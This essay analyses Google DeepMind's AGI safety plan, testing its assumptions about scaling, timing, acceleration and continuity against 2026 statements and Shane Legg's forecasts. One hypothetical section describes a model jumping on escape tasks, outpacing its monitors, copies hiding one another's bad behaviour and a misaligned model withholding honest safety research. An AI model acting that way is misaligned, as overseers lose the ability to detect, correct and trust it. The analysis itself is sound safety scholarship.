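Shah and colleagues assume that companies will keep building AI roughly as they do now, by applying ever more computing power and data to systems that learn and search. Most of the plan's techniques depend on this assumption because they fit into current training methods. As evidence, the paper cites data showing that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and a study that found no technical barrier to a 2030 training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. Two developments would prove the assumption wrong. If progress stalled, much of the research would lose its relevance, but the danger would also lessen. If a different kind of AI replaced today's, the company would have to "fundamentally reconsider" its approach.

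Part of this case is an argument from path dependence. AI companies have bought equipment and trained staff for the current methods, and switching would waste much of that investment. This lock-in is evidence for the forecast, although lock-in is usually a reason to worry about an organization.

The plan also assumes that AI will not stop improving when it matches the best humans. This is why it uses AI to supervise AI, and why Shah and colleagues expect AI to eventually do the vast majority of the intellectual work of AI safety. As evidence, they cite chess, where the best program has a rating of 3643 and the highest rating any person has reached is 2882. They also looked for a principled reason why progress would stop at human level and found none, though they call this evidence somewhat anecdotal. Finding a convincing reason would undermine the assumption, as would AI that kept leveling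 off at the level of top experts.

Google DeepMind's paper assumes only that powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, because published forecasts disagree widely and technology forecasts have a poor record. The company therefore wants safety measures that it can apply at short notice, and the paper leaves out research that might take many years to produce results. The 2030 assumption is so modest that only near-certainty that powerful AI is far away would overturn it, but people can still overstate it when they repeat it. For example, the title of Clark (2025), *Import AI 407*, includes the words "DeepMind sees AGI by 2030".

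The fourth assumption is that AI might speed up its own development. If it does, people will have little time to react to new problems, so AI would have to speed up safety research too. Shah and colleagues rely partly on an economic model whose key number, *r*, compares the returns to research effort with how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before when *r* is above 1, and more time when it is below 1.

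One study estimated *r* at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. In four other fields the median estimates were above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it overestimates growth. Strong evidence that *r* is well below 1 for AI research would weaken the case for runaway acceleration driven by software alone, though more chips could still speed up progress.

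### Why continuity matters most

If Google DeepMind's assumptions about human-level limits, timing and acceleration overstate AI progress, the company will mainly have prepared for dangers that come later or not at all. The fifth assumption, approximate continuity, is riskier because it lets the company prepare for fewer dangers.

Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities will rise fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort increase. The company can then test safety measures on today's models and fix the flaws before stronger models arrive. Those measures also only have to handle the capabilities it can foresee over the next several increases in scale, not arbitrarily powerful AI.

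The continuity assumption allows AI to improve at any speed from month to month. If AI takes over AI research, research effort could rise enormously within weeks, and a sudden leap in capability might still be in proportion to that effort, so continuity is compatible with some versions of MIRI's fast takeoff. MIRI and Google DeepMind disagree about whether anyone could learn enough along the way, and Google DeepMind's answer depends on automated safety research keeping up.

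The plan can still work if models' abilities sometimes jump unexpectedly, but the jumps must not be so large that a model goes in one step from failing at a task to doing it reliably, so frequent that the company lacks the resources to deal with them, or so general that many abilities improve at once. A jump in one narrow skill is less dangerous because a model usually needs several skills to carry out a harmful plan.

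There is some historical support for this. When many people are working to improve a technology, large jumps are rare, because solving one problem usually leaves others in the way. Broad measures of AI ability have also been fairly predictable. One study forecast scores on collections of tests to within 20 percentage points for a tenfold increase in computing power. Another forecast a model's average error across 17 tasks to within 1 point, using a twentieth of that model's computation.

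Performance on single tasks is less predictable. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct, including GPT-3 on arithmetic word problems. The two cases they describe each involved roughly ten times as much training computation, a larger increase than most new models get.

Some jumps come from how researchers score models. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 11% of such problems, and one that gets each step right 98% of the time solves 82%. Gradual improvement on each step can therefore produce a jump in the score. Shah and colleagues admit that this is not very reassuring, since the risk often depends on whether a model can complete the whole task.

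They also describe how a jump could happen without a new model. Someone outside the company could discover a better way of using a model already on sale, and users everywhere would suddenly have abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

Overall they consider the evidence for continuity "relatively robust". That seems fair for general ability measured at small steps. The evidence is weaker for the particular skills that matter most to safety, such as escaping from a test environment, because broad averages can scale smoothly even when one of those skills jumps.

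### If capability jumped between two tests

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities, in May 2024. The framework aimed to have models tested each time effective compute grew sixfold, among other occasions. Suppose a model succeeds at 20% of a set of escape tasks, the company expects its successor to manage 30%, and it considers 60% dangerous. If forecasts can be wrong by 20 points, the successor should score at most 50%, so the company can reasonably plan to finish its stronger safeguards in time for the model after that. If the successor instead scores 90%, it has passed the danger threshold and those safeguards may not be ready.

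The company's argument that its models are safe because they can't do much harm would fail first. That argument held for the old model, but staff may already be using the new one when the results come in. The test environment would also be too weak, because engineers had strengthened it for a model that escapes 30% of the time.

Monitoring might fail too, because the older models that check the new one's work may not understand what it is doing. The company could use the new model to check itself, but if it is misaligned, its copies might hide one another's bad behavior. Training would have had the same weakness, since overseers who could not follow the model's work might have rewarded bad behavior that looked good.

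The last loss is the hardest to repair. Google DeepMind expects each generation of AI to help align the next, which works only if the current generation is trying to help. Security measures might stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster, but they can't make it do honest research. The company could still delay the release, cut off the model's access to other systems and go back to the old model. It would then have to redo its safety work at a level of capability it had expected to reach later.

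Even if continuity held, progress could be so fast that the safeguards would come too late, as could also happen at Anthropic. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a sixfold increase takes about nine months. If it grows a hundredfold a year, the same increase takes less than five.

### What the company said about self-improvement in 2026

Google DeepMind has since reported on whether AI is speeding up its research. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also that AI is automating some parts of the research while people remain involved. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions.

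On November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had taken over as chief executive in August, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He told Morris (2026) that the lab had improved gradually, as investments it had chosen six or seven months earlier paid off. Al Bayan published the interview in Arabic as *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*.

Both statements can be true. If writing code takes 30% of researchers' time and AI makes it four times as fast, research overall speeds up by only about 29%. AI could also be doing a lot of the work while progress stays on its old trend, because new ideas are getting harder to find. Kavukcuoglu also spoke later, after the company had released three more models.

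The two accounts are harder to reconcile on what caused the recent gains. The news site Decrypt reported in October that the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment, while Kavukcuoglu gave much of the credit to self-improvement. The audiences also differed. A safety report has to reassure regulators, and Kavukcuoglu was speaking a month after investors had reacted badly to Alphabet's plan to spend $205 billion on AI. The October finding is better evidence because it came with measurements, but those measurements may already be out of date.

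Continuity is also hard for outsiders to check. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the model 53 points on an index of intelligence. That is 23 more than Google's last model above its smaller Flash class, released over seven months earlier, but only 12 more than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and OpenAI already had a model at 53. Whether 23 points is a jump depends on how much more computing power and research effort went into Argon, and outsiders don't have good figures for either. Google could therefore explain almost any leap by saying that automated research effort had leaped too.

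### Whether the plan has changed

The Frontier Safety Framework, like Anthropic's scaling policy, ties safeguards to capability thresholds. It has changed since April 2025. A September 2025 version added a threshold for harmful manipulation and put more emphasis on models used only internally. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind used separate thresholds for AI that accelerates AI research and AI that automates it. It listed progress too fast for human oversight to respond as one danger. The Argon report also assesses some risks against a second set of levels, abbreviated TCL, which suggests that the framework has changed again.

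The company does not seem to have published a new version of the five assumptions. It has less need to revise the one about timing, because it can use the plan at any time. But Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that by September the company was saying AGI is close. If AGI is close, the company has less time to work on the problems that the 2025 plan put off, including superintelligence.

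The part of the plan about acceleration needs a fuller update. Shah and colleagues expected AI to speed up safety research about as much as other AI research, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and preparing data. If Kavukcuoglu is right about self-improvement, the company should be able to measure whether safety research is keeping pace. A safety team that works 10% faster while the rest of the lab works 50% faster is falling behind, even if every assumption on the list is true.

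This change of leader is a weak test of how entrenched the plan's assumptions are, even though new leaders often revise plans more than their predecessors. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) links the restructuring to delayed models and a string of departures, not to a dispute about safety or timelines. Kavukcuoglu, who has worked at DeepMind since 2012, told Morris that its strategy and focus had not changed.

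### Shane Legg's forecast

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of the paper's authors, has kept almost the same forecast for more than a decade. In 2011 he gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. In late 2023 he still gave it a 50% chance by 2028. In December 2025 he gave the same odds for "minimal AGI", meaning AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

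Someone who considered only the passage of time would have moved the date later. If the 40 percentage points between 2018 and 2028 are spread evenly, Legg's 2011 forecast implied a 30% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2023. When it hadn't arrived by then, the chance for 2028 should have fallen from 50% to 29%. Returning to 50% required other evidence that was 2.5 times as likely if such AI arrives by 2028 as if it doesn't. The language models of 2020 to 2023 could reasonably be evidence that strong. The forecasts alone don't show whether Legg weighed both kinds of evidence or simply repeated an old number.

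Other forecasters have since moved toward Legg's date. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis has narrowed his forecast to two to three years, or 2028 to 2029. Legg had little reason to revise a forecast that the evidence increasingly supported, so the fact that he kept it is poor evidence of entrenchment.

Luck may have played a part. Shah and colleagues cite a review of 95 old predictions about AI, which found that forecasters often put its arrival 15 to 25 years away. The date Legg gave in 2011 was 17 years away, within that range, and a few such guesses were likely to look good later. Legg's forecast is unusual because the date did not change as it got closer. The end of 2028 will be a better test, especially if Legg says beforehand which tasks a minimal AGI must be able to do.

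### What a written list can do

Because Google DeepMind published its assumptions, outsiders can compare Kavukcuoglu's remark with the plan and ask whether safety research is keeping up. They can also see that a jump in capability would damage the plan more than an error about dates would. With OpenAI, outsiders had to infer many of the company's beliefs from its contracts.

But nothing in the paper obliges the company to act on what they find. Shah and colleagues expect the approach to evolve and say when they would have to rethink it, but they don't set a date for a review or assign anyone to carry it out. They also describe an unacceptable jump only in general terms. The company could fix much of this by publishing, before each major model, its forecast for the main safety tests and the size of error that would make it stop and reconsider. It would also have to report how much computing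 power and research effort went into the model, or at least show the figures to an outside evaluator.
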